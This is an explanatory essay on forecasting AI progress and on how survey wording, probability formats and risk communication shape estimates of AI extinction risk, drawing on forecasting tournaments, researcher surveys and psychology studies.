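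More recent evidence also points to an acceleration. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to a summary by Globaia, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate. If it is right, even a perfect projection of computing power would have missed the acceleration.

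Missing information fits the pattern of errors rather well, since the most accurate groups in Todd's review were the ones that probably knew the most. Company leaders see unreleased models, experts follow the research closely, and the public hears about results after publication. But company leaders also have a financial reason to predict rapid progress, so their forecasts would have looked good in a period of rapid progress even if they had no extra information.

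Caution may explain some of the rest. Superforecasters often start from how frequently similar things have happened, and dramatic technical advances are rare. Forecasters who are unsure also have good reason to shift their estimates toward a typical value, as in Landy's account of demographic errors. That shift would make forecasts too low when progress is unusually fast and too high when it is unusually slow.

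Finally, the many low forecasts are not independent evidence. A single development that surprised everyone, such as reasoning models, would have made forecasts of mathematics scores, coding ability and revenue all too low. Exponential growth bias may still have contributed, especially among the general public. To find out how much, researchers could give people the current training compute and its growth rate, then ask some of them to estimate future compute year by year, as Lammers and colleagues did with coronavirus cases.

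### Extending a trend too far

The opposite mistake is to assume that growth will continue at the same rate indefinitely. Lammers and colleagues' warning about the coronavirus was helpful, but people who applied it for long enough would have made this mistake. The US had about 200,000 cases at the end of March 2020. If cases had kept doubling every three days, they would have exceeded the country's population of about 330 million in early May.

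Exponential growth usually slows because something runs out. Schonger and Sele (2021) note in *Intuition and exponential growth* that a logistic model, which levels off at a limit, may therefore be better for the long run. In that model, the growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the limit has been used up. A quantity at 1% of its limit still grows at 99% of its original rate, so early data can look exponential and contain almost no information about where the limit is. Someone who correctly recognizes an exponential trend may still not know how long it will last.

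Growth in sales of AI computing power has already slowed once. According to Epoch AI, the computing power sold each quarter was growing about sixfold a year in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Over three years, the earlier rate would multiply quarterly sales by 216, and the later rate by about 16. Someone who assumed the 2023 rate would last could therefore do the arithmetic correctly and still get an estimate more than ten times too high.

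Growth in training compute may slow too. The length of training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year, and Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. On the current trend, runs would reach that limit around 2027. If they then stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of 5-fold, and a tenfold increase would take 22 months instead of 17. Companies might make up the difference by using more chips.

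The largest training runs can't keep taking a larger share of the world's computing power forever, because training compute is growing about twice as fast each year as the computing power of new chips. Suppose the largest run uses 1% of the world's supply. If its share doubles every year, it will need the whole supply in less than seven years. Similarly, Epoch AI says that the leading companies as a whole have grown faster than the industry by taking a larger share of its chips, but that once their share is large, they will be able to grow only about as fast as total production. This doesn't mean that a slowdown is imminent, and Epoch AI expects the main trends to continue through 2030, according to its trends page.

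O'Neill and colleagues warn against underestimating AI's growth, but their own projection could lead readers to overestimate it. They calculate that AI will be about 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4 by 2030, based on a trend in which the difficulty of tasks that AI can complete doubles every seven months. The arithmetic is roughly right. But difficulty here means how long a task takes a person, and completing tasks that are 5,000 times longer is not the same as being 5,000 times more capable. They acknowledge that the trend may not apply to real-world tasks, but readers may remember the 5,000 figure without that caveat.

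Some prominent predictions have clearly set dates that were too early. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, had graded five predictions by September 2026 and marked four as missed, including predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021 and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. These five were chosen because they had attracted attention, so they are weak evidence about forecasters in general. They are also consistent with Todd's review, since some people can make bold predictions too early while most people expect too little.

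### How much energy does a chatbot use?

Researchers have rarely measured how well people judge quantities related to AI, but they have for the energy a chatbot uses to answer a question. *From Perception to Action* (Patkar, Rani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 77 people, mostly from universities and technical jobs, in March and April 2025. Nearly 95% believed they were at least somewhat aware of how much energy AI uses, yet the researchers concluded that 88.3% misestimated it.

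The figure of 88.3% is hard to defend. It covers 68 people: 37 who said a ChatGPT query used five times as much energy as a Google search, 25 who said ten times, and six who said twice. The researchers put the true figures at 0.3 to 0.4 watt-hours for the query and 0.04 for the search, which means the query uses 7.5 to 10 times as much. The people who answered "ten times" were therefore about right, and those who answered "five times" were off by a factor of two at most. Together, these two groups made up 81% of the sample.

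People did worse on the other question, which asked how many ChatGPT queries would use as much energy as fully charging an iPhone 14. The correct answer was about 30 to 40. None of the 77 people's reported answers fell in that range, but 36 gave one of the two closest, 20 or 50. Another 20 answered 100, and 21 answered 1,000 or 10,000, which underestimates the energy per query by more than a factor of ten. The same people look well or badly informed depending on the comparison, and the researchers designed these questions to explore people's impressions, not to test their knowledge.

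Some respondents may have remembered what they had read. Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation by Omission*, examined 100 news articles about ChatGPT's energy use published by April 11, 2025, when the survey was open. Fifty-three of them included the claim that a query uses 3 watt-hours, or ten times as much energy as a Google search. Only five urged caution about such figures.

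Luccioni and colleagues traced the claim to a 2023 interview in which John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company, said that an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times as much as a search. Hennessy had no connection with OpenAI and was talking about cost, not energy. Someone then took the figure of 0.3 watt-hours per search from a 2009 Google blog post and multiplied it by ten to get 3 watt-hours.

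A ratio can stay roughly right even when the numbers behind it are wrong. Patkar and colleagues put both the query and the search at roughly a tenth of the older energy estimates, so "ten times a Google search" remains about right, while "3 watt-hours" is about ten times too high. If Google's 2009 figure still applied to searches, though, a query and a search would use about the same amount of energy, and the two respondents who gave that answer would be correct.

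There is also no single correct figure for the energy an AI query uses. In the measurements that Luccioni and colleagues collected, the energy chips used for 1,000 queries ranged from 0.06 watt-hours for a tiny model to more than 3,400 watt-hours for a large one, a difference of almost five orders of magnitude. Someone who gives a wrong figure for "an AI query" may therefore be thinking of a different model rather than misjudging large numbers.

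## Why do estimates of AI extinction risk change so much with the question?

Nobody can measure the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Published figures come mostly from surveys, and changing the question can change the answers by several orders of magnitude. In one case, the median answer from the same sample of college graduates went from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

### From 2% to 1 in 30 million

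The graduates answered surveys attached to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 contest. Its 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts and debated them online from June to October. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the experts' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 was 6%, and the superforecasters' was 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the AI experts' median was 3% and the superforecasters' was 0.38%.

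The institute also put the same questions to 912 college graduates, whose median estimates were 5% for any cause and 2% for AI. Both fell between the experts' and the superforecasters' medians. Ezra Karger, who led the project, joked in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that the researchers could apparently have skipped the forecasters and asked people on the internet.

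The institute then asked the same sample a different kind of question. Respondents first saw ten reference probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning in one's lifetime, and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming US president. Then they filled in the X in "1 in X".

| Cause of extinction by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X" | Ratio | Expected deaths, first answer | Expected deaths, second answer |
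|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 | 400 million | 533 |
| AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 | 160 million | 267 |

The ratio for AI is

0.02 × 30,000,000 = 600,000

and the expected deaths assume a population of eight billion. Suppose a $1 billion program could remove the whole risk from AI. It would cost about $6 per expected death prevented if the chance is 2%, and about $3.75 million if it is 1 in 30 million.

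The choice of the median also matters, because expected deaths depend on the average, which a few high answers can dominate. If one respondent in 100 had stuck to 2% and the rest had answered zero, the average would still be 1 in 5,000.

The ratio of the median estimate for AI to the median for all causes changed little, from 40% in the first survey to 50% in the second. Respondents may therefore have a much steadier sense of how AI compares with other dangers than of how likely any of them is, although the ratio of two medians is only a rough guide to what individuals thought.

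### What could have caused the drop?

The second survey changed the format and added examples at the same time, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

The format could matter because most percentages people see are between 1 and 99. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but extremely unlikely may write 1% or 2%, since 0.000003% looks absurd. People see "1 in X" odds for lotteries and freak accidents, where X is often in the millions.

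The examples could matter because of anchoring, the tendency of estimates to move toward a number people have just seen. Several of the ten numbers respondents saw were tiny. The examples may also have led respondents to think the researchers expected tiny answers, especially since respondents had already answered once.

Either change would have more influence on people without a settled view. In Landy's model of hedging, an unsure person shifts an answer toward a typical value. Suppose a respondent privately thinks the chance is one in a million, regards 50% as typical, and gives the two equal weight. In log-odds, one in a million is −13.8 and 50% is 0. The midpoint is −6.9, so the respondent answers about 0.1%. If the examples make 1 in 300,000 seem typical instead, the same respondent answers about 1 in 550,000, which is lower by a factor of 550 even though the private estimate hasn't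 changed. This is only an illustration, since nobody fitted the model to these surveys.

The institute later repeated the second survey without the smallest examples. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that several respondents chose the lowest number on the list. He thought these people might be badly calibrated, or might just want to say that the risk is very low. In the second case, it would be a mistake to multiply their number by eight billion.

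Percentages can serve the same purpose. Karger recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then the chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was optimistic about the chance that AI would cause human extinction. When the journalist asked whether that meant zero, Khan said no, maybe 15%. She apparently found this reassuring, though it is five times the median estimate of the tournament's AI experts.

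Researchers would need to vary the format and the examples independently to separate the explanations. A commenter on the institute's announcement proposed most of this experiment. One group would see tiny probabilities as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning, and another would see only common events in the "1 in X" format, such as 1 in 6 for rolling a five. The examples would be the main cause if the first group still gave tiny answers, and the format would be the main cause if the second group did. A third group could answer in the "1 in X" format without seeing any examples.

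### Do reference probabilities make answers more accurate?

The lower answers might be more accurate, because reference probabilities teach people how unlikely rare events are, or less accurate, because they pull down estimates that were already reasonable. Extinction surveys can't settle which is true. Even for a known type of event with a one-in-a-billion chance, researchers would almost never see it happen, so forecasts of 1% and one in a million would usually look equally right.

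However, researchers can test the methods on rare events with good statistics. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting, and Rodriguez guessed below one in a million. After Karger mentioned that the chance of dying from lightning was about 1 in 300,000, Rodriguez changed the answer to 1 in 70,000, which was much closer to the true figure, which Karger put at about 1 in 50,000. The reference probability raised the estimate here, so examples do not always push answers down. This was a demonstration with one person, and Karger did not know whether it would work on average.

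*Input sought on next steps for the XPT* (Morris, 2023) describes the institute's plans to test whether top forecasters can judge tiny probabilities without contradicting themselves, and whether they are accurate in simulated worlds where the researchers know the true chances. By September 2024, Pavel Atanasov, one of Karger's collaborators, was running a large experiment on low-probability forecasts. Karger said that answers from a few hundred people suggested some ways of asking produce more accurate forecasts, but wasn't sure the result would hold up.

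Even a clear result would not fully apply to AI extinction, because lightning deaths have a base rate (a record of how often they happened in the past) and AI extinction has none. Karger suggested narrowing this gap with intermediate questions, such as the chance that lightning will kill a random person 50 years from now, when technology may have changed the risk.

### Would experts' answers also collapse?

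The public surveys raised the question of whether answering in percentages had also affected the tournament forecasters' estimates of 3% and 0.38%. In the discussion under the announcement, a critic asked whether high expert estimates of AI risk were just a result of anchoring.

An institute employee, speaking personally, replied that the size of the effect on the public had surprised the team, but that the effect on the tournament was probably smaller. The employee said that most of the experts had already formed views on the subject and that superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities. The critic agreed that the effect would be smaller but thought it could still be huge. If the "1 in X" format divided the experts' estimates by 10,000 instead of almost a million, their 3% would become about 1 in 330,000.

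Some evidence supports the employee's view. For extinction caused by AI by 2030, the superforecasters' median was 0.0001%, or one in a million, and the AI experts' was 0.02%. Both groups were evidently able to give very small numbers as percentages. A reluctance to go below 1% therefore doesn't easily explain their much higher figures for 2100, though the percentage format could still have had some influence.

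The critic also pointed to the tournament's background material on AI, which listed seven earlier forecasts, four of them 5%. Experts may have hesitated to give estimates far from 5%. But superforecasters had access to the same material, and their median estimate was less than a tenth of that figure, so the list cannot have influenced everyone equally. Anchors can also lower estimates. One participant, who put the risk at 22%, suspected that others did not want to look more extreme than the 10% that the material presented as a pessimist's view.

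Karger said in 2024 that the institute had not yet tested the reference probabilities on superforecasters or experts. Until someone does, nobody can say how much of the effect found in the public also occurs in those groups.

### How AI researchers respond to wording

Surveys of AI researchers show that wording affects even experts' answers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the first survey in the series, which asked some researchers for the year by which an event would have a given probability, and others for the probability of the event by a given year. The two wordings are logically equivalent, but which one researchers saw affected their answers to every prediction question.

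*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) found the effect again in a survey of 2,778 researchers in late 2023. One question was about machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Researchers who named a year put a 50% chance of such machines 17 years away, and those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. The forecast was 2047 when the survey asked about all tasks and 2116 when it asked about all occupations. Those two questions differ slightly, but are similar enough that Grace and colleagues found the gap surprising.

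The survey also asked about extinction in several ways. The median estimate was 5% for the probability that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and 10% for the probability that humans' inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. The second probability cannot be higher than the first, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause that outcome.

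Different researchers answered each version, so no one contradicted themselves. The estimates probably differed because naming a cause makes a disaster easier to imagine. The medians make the difference look larger than it was. Across three versions of the question, the share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance ranged only from 41.2% to 51.4%. People tend to choose round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so the median can double when a small share of respondents choose 10% instead of 5%.

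Answers to a single question can also produce very different headlines. Kauk (2026) analyzed the 1,321 researchers' answers to the general version in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. The median was 5%, the average was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. A reader who sees "5%" in one article and "16%" in another may conclude that researchers have become more worried, even though both figures summarize the same answers.

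Kauk then put the general question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk thinks the models probably repeat what people have written, including published polls, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Someone who uses a chatbot to check a survey figure may therefore get an answer based on the same survey.

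### When the question and the headline don't match

Published results sometimes describe a different question from the one respondents answered. The Forecasting Research Institute later set up a panel of AI experts that it surveys repeatedly. It gave them three scenarios for AI progress by 2030 and reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the fastest one. The survey had asked what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose that scenario as the best description of events.

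The two can differ a lot. Suppose an expert sees a 10% chance of rapid progress. The expert thinks 80% of the panel would call it rapid if it happened, and that 15% would do so even if it didn't. The best forecast of the share is

0.10 × 80% + 0.90 × 15% = 21.5%

which is more than twice the expert's probability of rapid progress. Someone who reads 21.5% as the expert's own belief will think the expert is much more confident than is really the case.

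After readers noticed the mismatch, the institute corrected its report. Karger defended the format because researchers can score the answers in 2030, when people may still disagree about which scenario came true. But at least one respondent, a superforecaster, admitted answering the simpler question by mistake. If others did the same, the 23% mixes answers to two questions, and correcting the report cannot separate them. This question was about progress rather than extinction, but respondents could make the same mistake in any survey that asks them to predict other people's opinions.

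### Can a tiny probability be trusted?

A tiny estimate can be wrong even if its author never took part in a survey. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) consider a scientific report that calculates a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe. The calculation gives the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. To get the overall chance, a reader must also allow for the possibility that it is not:

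P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Here X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument has a flaw, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. Then

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

or just over one in a million. This is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

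The chance that an argument contains a flaw is probably at least one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers in a large medical database if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Even in hospitals, where a mistake can kill someone, about 1% to 2% of drug doses are wrong. An argument can also fail because its theory or model is wrong, even if every calculation is correct.

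A mistake in the argument could also mean that the true risk is lower, but Ord and colleagues argue that when an estimate is already close to zero, there is almost no room below it and a great deal above it. For a risk of 10%, the same correction hardly matters. The problem never goes away, because no argument is certain, but a second argument that does not depend on the first can reduce it. If two independent arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million.

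The paper's main example is particle collider safety, but its formula also applies to AI. Suppose someone argues that the chance of extinction from AI is 1 in 30 million. If there is a 1% chance that the argument is wrong, and a 1% chance of extinction in that case, the overall chance is about 1 in 10,000, or about 3,000 times as high. To defend 1 in 30 million, the person would have to be extremely confident in the argument, or think extinction almost impossible even if the argument is wrong.

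The formula shows that a very small estimate needs support from an argument that is almost certainly right. The college graduates offered no such argument, so their 1 in 30 million deserves little weight as an estimate of the risk, whatever it reveals about their opinions. The formula does not establish the public's 2% or any other particular figure, because the chance of extinction if the argument fails is itself a judgment, and people may give a different number for it depending on the question. Nor does a 1% chance of error in an analysis mean that the risk is at least 1%, because that 1% must be multiplied by the chance of extinction if the analysis is wrong.

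### Which published figures can be compared?

The figures below all appear in discussions of how likely AI is to destroy humanity, but they answer several different questions.

| Who answered | Outcome caused by AI | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| College graduates, percentage | Extinction | 2100 | 2% |
| College graduates, "1 in X" with examples | Extinction | 2100 | 1 in 30 million |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
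| AI experts in the tournament | Extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, general version | Extinction or severe disempowerment | None | 5% |
| AI researchers, loss of control | Extinction or severe disempowerment | None | 10% |
| Language models, general version | Extinction or severe disempowerment | None | 10% |

Comparing the tournament's experts with its superforecasters is sound because both groups answered the same question in the same format. The groups disagreed, and four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views, according to *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). The comparison does not show what AI experts in general think, since the participants were volunteers and about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common. It also does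 not show who is right. The two groups were about equally accurate on 38 shorter-term questions, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

Comparing the tournament experts' 3% with the researchers' 5% is much less informative. The researchers' question had no deadline and included disempowerment, which people could survive. The tournament counted humanity as extinct only if about 5,000 or fewer people were left, which would require the death of 99.99994% of the population. A commenter on Morris's post suspected that many forecasters were instead imagining losses of 99% to 99.99%, which would leave 80 million to 800,000 survivors.

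A question's deadline and definitions can make people seem to disagree more or less than they do. In a later project, the institute brought together 22 people with strong views on AI risk. The worried group put the risk by 2100 at 25% and the skeptics put it at 0.1%, a 250-fold difference. When the institute asked about the next 1,000 years and also counted disasters in which AI kills at least half of humanity and makes life much worse for the rest, the worried group said 40% and the skeptics said 30%. Much of their disagreement was about when AI would become dangerous.

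Whether two groups appear to converge can also depend on whether the gap between them is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. Early in the tournament, AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 6% and superforecasters put it at 0.5%. By the end, their estimates were 3% and 0.38%. The gap had shrunk by more than half, from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' estimate was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from 12 times. The difference in percentage points matters for expected deaths, while the ratio is a better measure of how differently the two groups see the world, so an article that gives only one can mislead.

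Comparisons between dangers within one survey, using one format, are more reliable than absolute levels, as the graduates' fairly stable ranking of AI against all causes suggests. A change over time is informative if the question, the format and the kind of respondent stayed the same. But the fall from 2% to 1 in 30 million is not evidence that the public became less worried, and the language models' 10% does not support the researchers' 10%.

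People who need an estimate of extinction risk for a decision can try several. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) did this with the tournament's forecasts. In its model of a coming dangerous period, the experts' forecasts implied a yearly extinction risk 143 times as high as the superforecasters' did, a large enough gap to affect whether faster scientific progress looks desirable. Karger advises checking whether a conclusion holds at both 0.3% and 3%. If it does, the disagreement between experts and superforecasters doesn't matter for that decision; otherwise, the decision depends on a number that nobody knows how to measure.

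## How do people respond when told that a catastrophe has a small probability?

In experiments with money, insurance and accidents, people sometimes give small chances too much weight and sometimes treat them as zero. Either response could affect how much readers worry about a published 1% chance that AI causes human extinction, and what they would give up to prevent it. This is an inference, because none of the experiments described here varied the stated probability of an AI catastrophe. The direct evidence about AI comes from polls and one survey of an audience.

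### How much weight does a 1% chance get?

A 1% chance of losing $1,000 has an expected loss of $10. Prospect theory replaces the probability p with a decision weight w(p), and researchers call the gap between the two probability weighting. *Rediscovering Risk* explains that the weight describes how a person uses a stated probability, so someone can fully believe that a chance is 1% and still act as if it were higher.

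In the version that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992, the weight for a loss is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

with γ at about 0.69 for their typical participant. For a 1% chance, 0.01^0.69 is 0.0417 and 0.99^0.69 is 0.9931, so

w(0.01) = 0.0417 / (0.0417 + 0.9931)^1.449 ≈ 0.040

People weigh a 1% chance as if it were 4%, so someone who values every dollar equally would pay $40 instead of $10 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $1,000.

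| Probability | Decision weight | Weight divided by probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.007% | 72 |
| 0.1% | 0.84% | 8.4 |
| 1% | 4.0% | 4.0 |
| 10% | 17% | 1.7 |
| 50% | 45% | 0.9 |

An increase from 1% to 10% multiplies the probability by ten but the weight by only 4.3. The first two rows are extrapolations, because the smallest chance in Tversky and Kahneman's gambles was 1%. They had warned in their original 1979 paper that people either ignore very unlikely events or give them too much weight, so no smooth curve is reliable close to zero.

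### Described and experienced risks

*Valuing Insurance Against Small Probability Risks* (Mankai, Marchand and Le, 2023) combined 38 studies of what people would pay to insure against material losses with a probability of 5% or less. On average, people offered 87% of the expected loss. For a 1% chance of losing $1,000, where the expected loss is $10, that would be $8.70. About 71% of the estimates were below the expected loss, but 14% were more than double it.

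Offers averaged 64% of the expected loss in surveys and 146% in experiments. One likely reason is that experimenters usually state the probability, while many surveys ask homeowners or farmers about a danger they live with and leave them to judge how likely it is. Mankai and colleagues found that offers were lower when a study did not state the probability.

People who judge a risk from experience have usually seen too few years of it. If a flood has a 1% chance of happening each year, the chance of seeing none in 20 years is

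0.99^20 ≈ 82%

If a river has a 1% chance of flooding each year, most people who have known it for 20 years will never have seen it flood, and may conclude that it doesn't. People who read the 1% figure may instead give it too much weight.

This explanation fits the insurance results, but the studies differed in other ways. Offers were higher in laboratories and when researchers paid people to take part. They averaged 45% of the expected loss in China and 159% in Germany.

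An average can also hide opposite reactions. If half of a group would pay nothing to avoid a $10 expected loss and the other half would pay $20, the average matches the expected loss even though nobody would pay that amount. *High Stakes Decision Making* describes laboratory experiments in which many people bid zero for insurance, apparently because the chance of a loss seemed too small to bother with. It adds that many residents near proposed nuclear waste sites dismiss the risk as negligible.

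Human extinction has never happened, so people who rely on experience tend to put its probability at zero. People who rely on published estimates may overreact to the same danger. A poll that reports only average concern about AI could hide this split.

### When dread matters more than the odds

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the term "probability neglect" for cases in which people focus on a frightening outcome and largely ignore its likelihood. *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* describes an experiment by Rottenstreich and Hsee, who asked some people to imagine a study that might give them a short, painful but harmless electric shock, and others to imagine one that might cost them $20. Each person said how much they would pay to avoid taking part.

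| Chance of the bad outcome | Median payment to avoid losing $20 | Median payment to avoid the shock |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1 | $7 |
| 99% | $18 | $10 |

When the probability of the shock rose 99-fold, the amount people would pay to avoid it rose by less than half. Payments to avoid losing money were much more sensitive to probability, though people still offered $1 to avoid an expected loss of 20 cents, which is about what probability weighting predicts.

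The insurance studies give less support to probability neglect. Mankai and colleagues estimate that when the stated probability is one percentage point lower, offers are about 30% higher relative to the expected loss. Someone who would pay $20 to avoid a 2% chance of losing $1,000 would then pay about $13 to avoid a 1% chance. That is more than the proportional $10, but less than the $20 they would pay if they ignored the probability. The two results are compatible because Mankai and colleagues left out risks to health and life, which are the most likely to cause dread.

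How people respond to a small probability of an AI catastrophe may depend largely on whether they picture it. A vivid story about extinction could make a 1% risk as alarming as a 10% risk, while a number in a table could leave readers unmoved by either. However, participants in these experiments did not read about AI, and a painful shock is much easier to imagine than the end of humanity.

### Comparisons that give a small number meaning

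People may also fail to react to a probability because they can't tell whether it is high or low. Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001), in *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, gave people the likelihood of serious accidents at chemical plants, along with comparisons such as the risk of dying in a car accident. When judging which plants were safer, people barely distinguished between risks that differed by large factors until they had fairly detailed context.

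Describing other situations at different points on the probability scale helped people tell small probabilities apart, because they could draw on their own feelings about those risks. Kunreuther and colleagues explain this with the idea behind Hsee's dictionary experiment, that people can hardly evaluate a number on its own. Their study is especially relevant to AI because it dealt with rare disasters. But it measured how safe chemical plants seemed, and people who can rank two plants correctly may still not support different policies for them.

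A risk ladder applies the same idea by listing familiar risks in order of probability and marking where a new one belongs. Ritchie (2005), in *The Improbability Scale*, proposed a numerical version:

IS = −log₁₀(p)

A certain event scores 0, and each point higher means an event is ten times less likely. Having a birthday tomorrow scores 2.6, being struck by lightning in a given year 5.4, and winning the Powerball jackpot 8.1. A 1% chance of extinction would score 2.0, and the college graduates' figure of 1 in 30 million would score 7.5.

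Ritchie did not test the scale, and it has obvious problems. A higher score means less danger, and a tenfold difference in risk changes the score by only one point, just as a tenfold difference in training compute changes the exponent by only one. The list also mixes time periods, since the lightning figure covers a year and the lottery figure a single drawing. A 1% chance of extinction between the end of 2026 and 2100, spread evenly, is about 1 in 7,400 a year, which scores 3.9 instead of 2.0. Listing extinction by 2100 next to the one-year lightning figure would therefore be misleading.

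### Percentages, odds, pictures and words

Most tests of formats come from medicine, where a risk of 1% counts as small. Several of the formats are awkward for much smaller risks. The icon array in the table is a grid of 1,000 figures, with the affected ones in a different color.

| Format | 10% chance | 1% chance | 1 in 30 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 10% | 1% | 0.0000033% |
| "1 in X" | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 30 million |
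| Constant denominator | 3 million in 30 million | 300,000 in 30 million | 1 in 30 million |
| Icon array | 100 colored figures | 10 colored figures | None |

The "1 in X" format makes a stated risk seem larger. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* reports an experiment in which perceived risk was 30 percentage points higher with "1 in x" than with an equivalent percentage. It was 11 points higher with "x in 100" and 13 points higher with "x in 1,000". The smallest risk in this comparison was 0.1%, where the gaps between formats may already have been narrowing, so the effect could be weaker for rarer events.

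The effect also appears outside health. *Numerical format and public perception of foreign immigration growth rates* describes a study in which 534 people saw a growth rate as either "1 in X" or a percentage. The increase seemed high or very high to 76.5% of the "1 in X" group and 54.1% of the percentage group. Both studies measured impressions, and a format that makes people more worried doesn't necessarily help them understand the number.

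These results don't necessarily conflict with the finding that the college graduates' extinction estimates fell sharply when they answered in the "1 in X" format, because choosing a number is a different task from reacting to one you are given.

Another difficulty with "1 in X" is that a larger X means a smaller risk, which readers have to remember when comparing 1 in 100 with 1 in 1,000. A constant denominator avoids this, since readers can compare 10 in 1,000 with 1 in 1,000 by looking at the first number. The COVID-19 experiment suggests that the choice between denominators of 100 and 1,000 hardly affects concern, since perceived risk differed by only two points, but it doesn't show whether a constant denominator makes comparisons more accurate. For very rare events, a constant denominator replaces tiny probabilities with large counts, such as 300,000 in 30 million, which many people also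 find hard to judge.

Medical writers often recommend natural frequencies, such as "10 out of 100 people like you". *Beyond Fracture Probability*, a medical review, says people consistently find them easier to understand than percentages. But *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for developers of patient decision aids, describes both formats as clear if they state who is at risk and over what period, as in "every year 10% of those with pre-diabetes will develop diabetes". It describes "the chance of developing diabetes is 10%" as unclear because the statement doesn't specify 10% of whom.

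Natural frequencies could seriously mislead readers about extinction. "1 in 100 people will die" describes a disaster that kills about 80 million people and spares everyone else. A 1% chance of extinction has the same expected death toll, but either everyone dies or nobody does. A correct frequency would have to count possible futures instead of people, as in "humanity dies out in 1 of 100 futures like ours". The medical experiments do not show whether readers would find that easier to understand than "1%".

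Icon arrays have the same problem, since readers will naturally take the colored figures for victims. The evidence for them in medicine is also mixed. In *Too Worried to Judge*, participants found icon arrays easier to understand than frequencies, and they rated risks of 20% and 33% differently when they saw icons but equivalently when they saw frequencies. People often lack this kind of sensitivity with small risks, but both of these risks were large. The icons also had a stronger emotional effect, so they may not be a neutral aid.

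*Comparing the impact of an icon array versus a bar graph* notes that little research shows icon arrays to be better than other graphs for people who struggle with numbers or charts. It cites a survey in which people enrolled in Medicaid, the US health program for people with low incomes, understood bar graphs significantly better than icon arrays. Size also limits the use of icon arrays for rare risks, since showing 1 in 30 million takes 30 million figures, which would cover 30 square meters at one per square millimeter.

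Readers interpret words such as "unlikely" very differently. *Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects* compared descriptions in words alone with descriptions that also gave numbers. People who saw only words gave higher and less accurate estimates of the risk, and thought the side effects more likely. Format accounted for 36% of the variation in the estimates that other factors in the analysis left unexplained, and for 34% of the variation in accuracy. These large effects were stronger for low probabilities. Adding a number to a phrase like "a small risk of extinction" is therefore probably worthwhile, although a side effect that counts as rare in medicine may still be far more common than 1 in 1,000.

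### How much risk from AI would people accept?

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that nobody can settle how safe AI should be until society agrees on how much risk it will accept in return for the benefits. The paper says discussions of AI governance have largely skipped this step, in contrast to Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped to found probabilistic risk analysis and thought the method had to account for public attitudes and values.

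Polls have asked Americans about the trade-off between making AI safer and keeping the US ahead without stating the probability of a catastrophe. Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, reports in *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026) that the firm Public First surveyed Americans for Politico in September 2026. In that survey, 43% would accept falling behind other countries to make AI safer, while 37% would accept the risk to keep the US in the lead. When asked about more advanced systems, 48% supported pausing development and 31% wanted it to continue.

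In the same poll, 17% thought it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity, 46% called the risk large or moderate, and 15% called it small. If the medical results carry over, people mean different probabilities by these words. One respondent may use "moderate" to mean 2% and another 40%, so the poll doesn't show what probability the 37% who would accept the risk had in mind.

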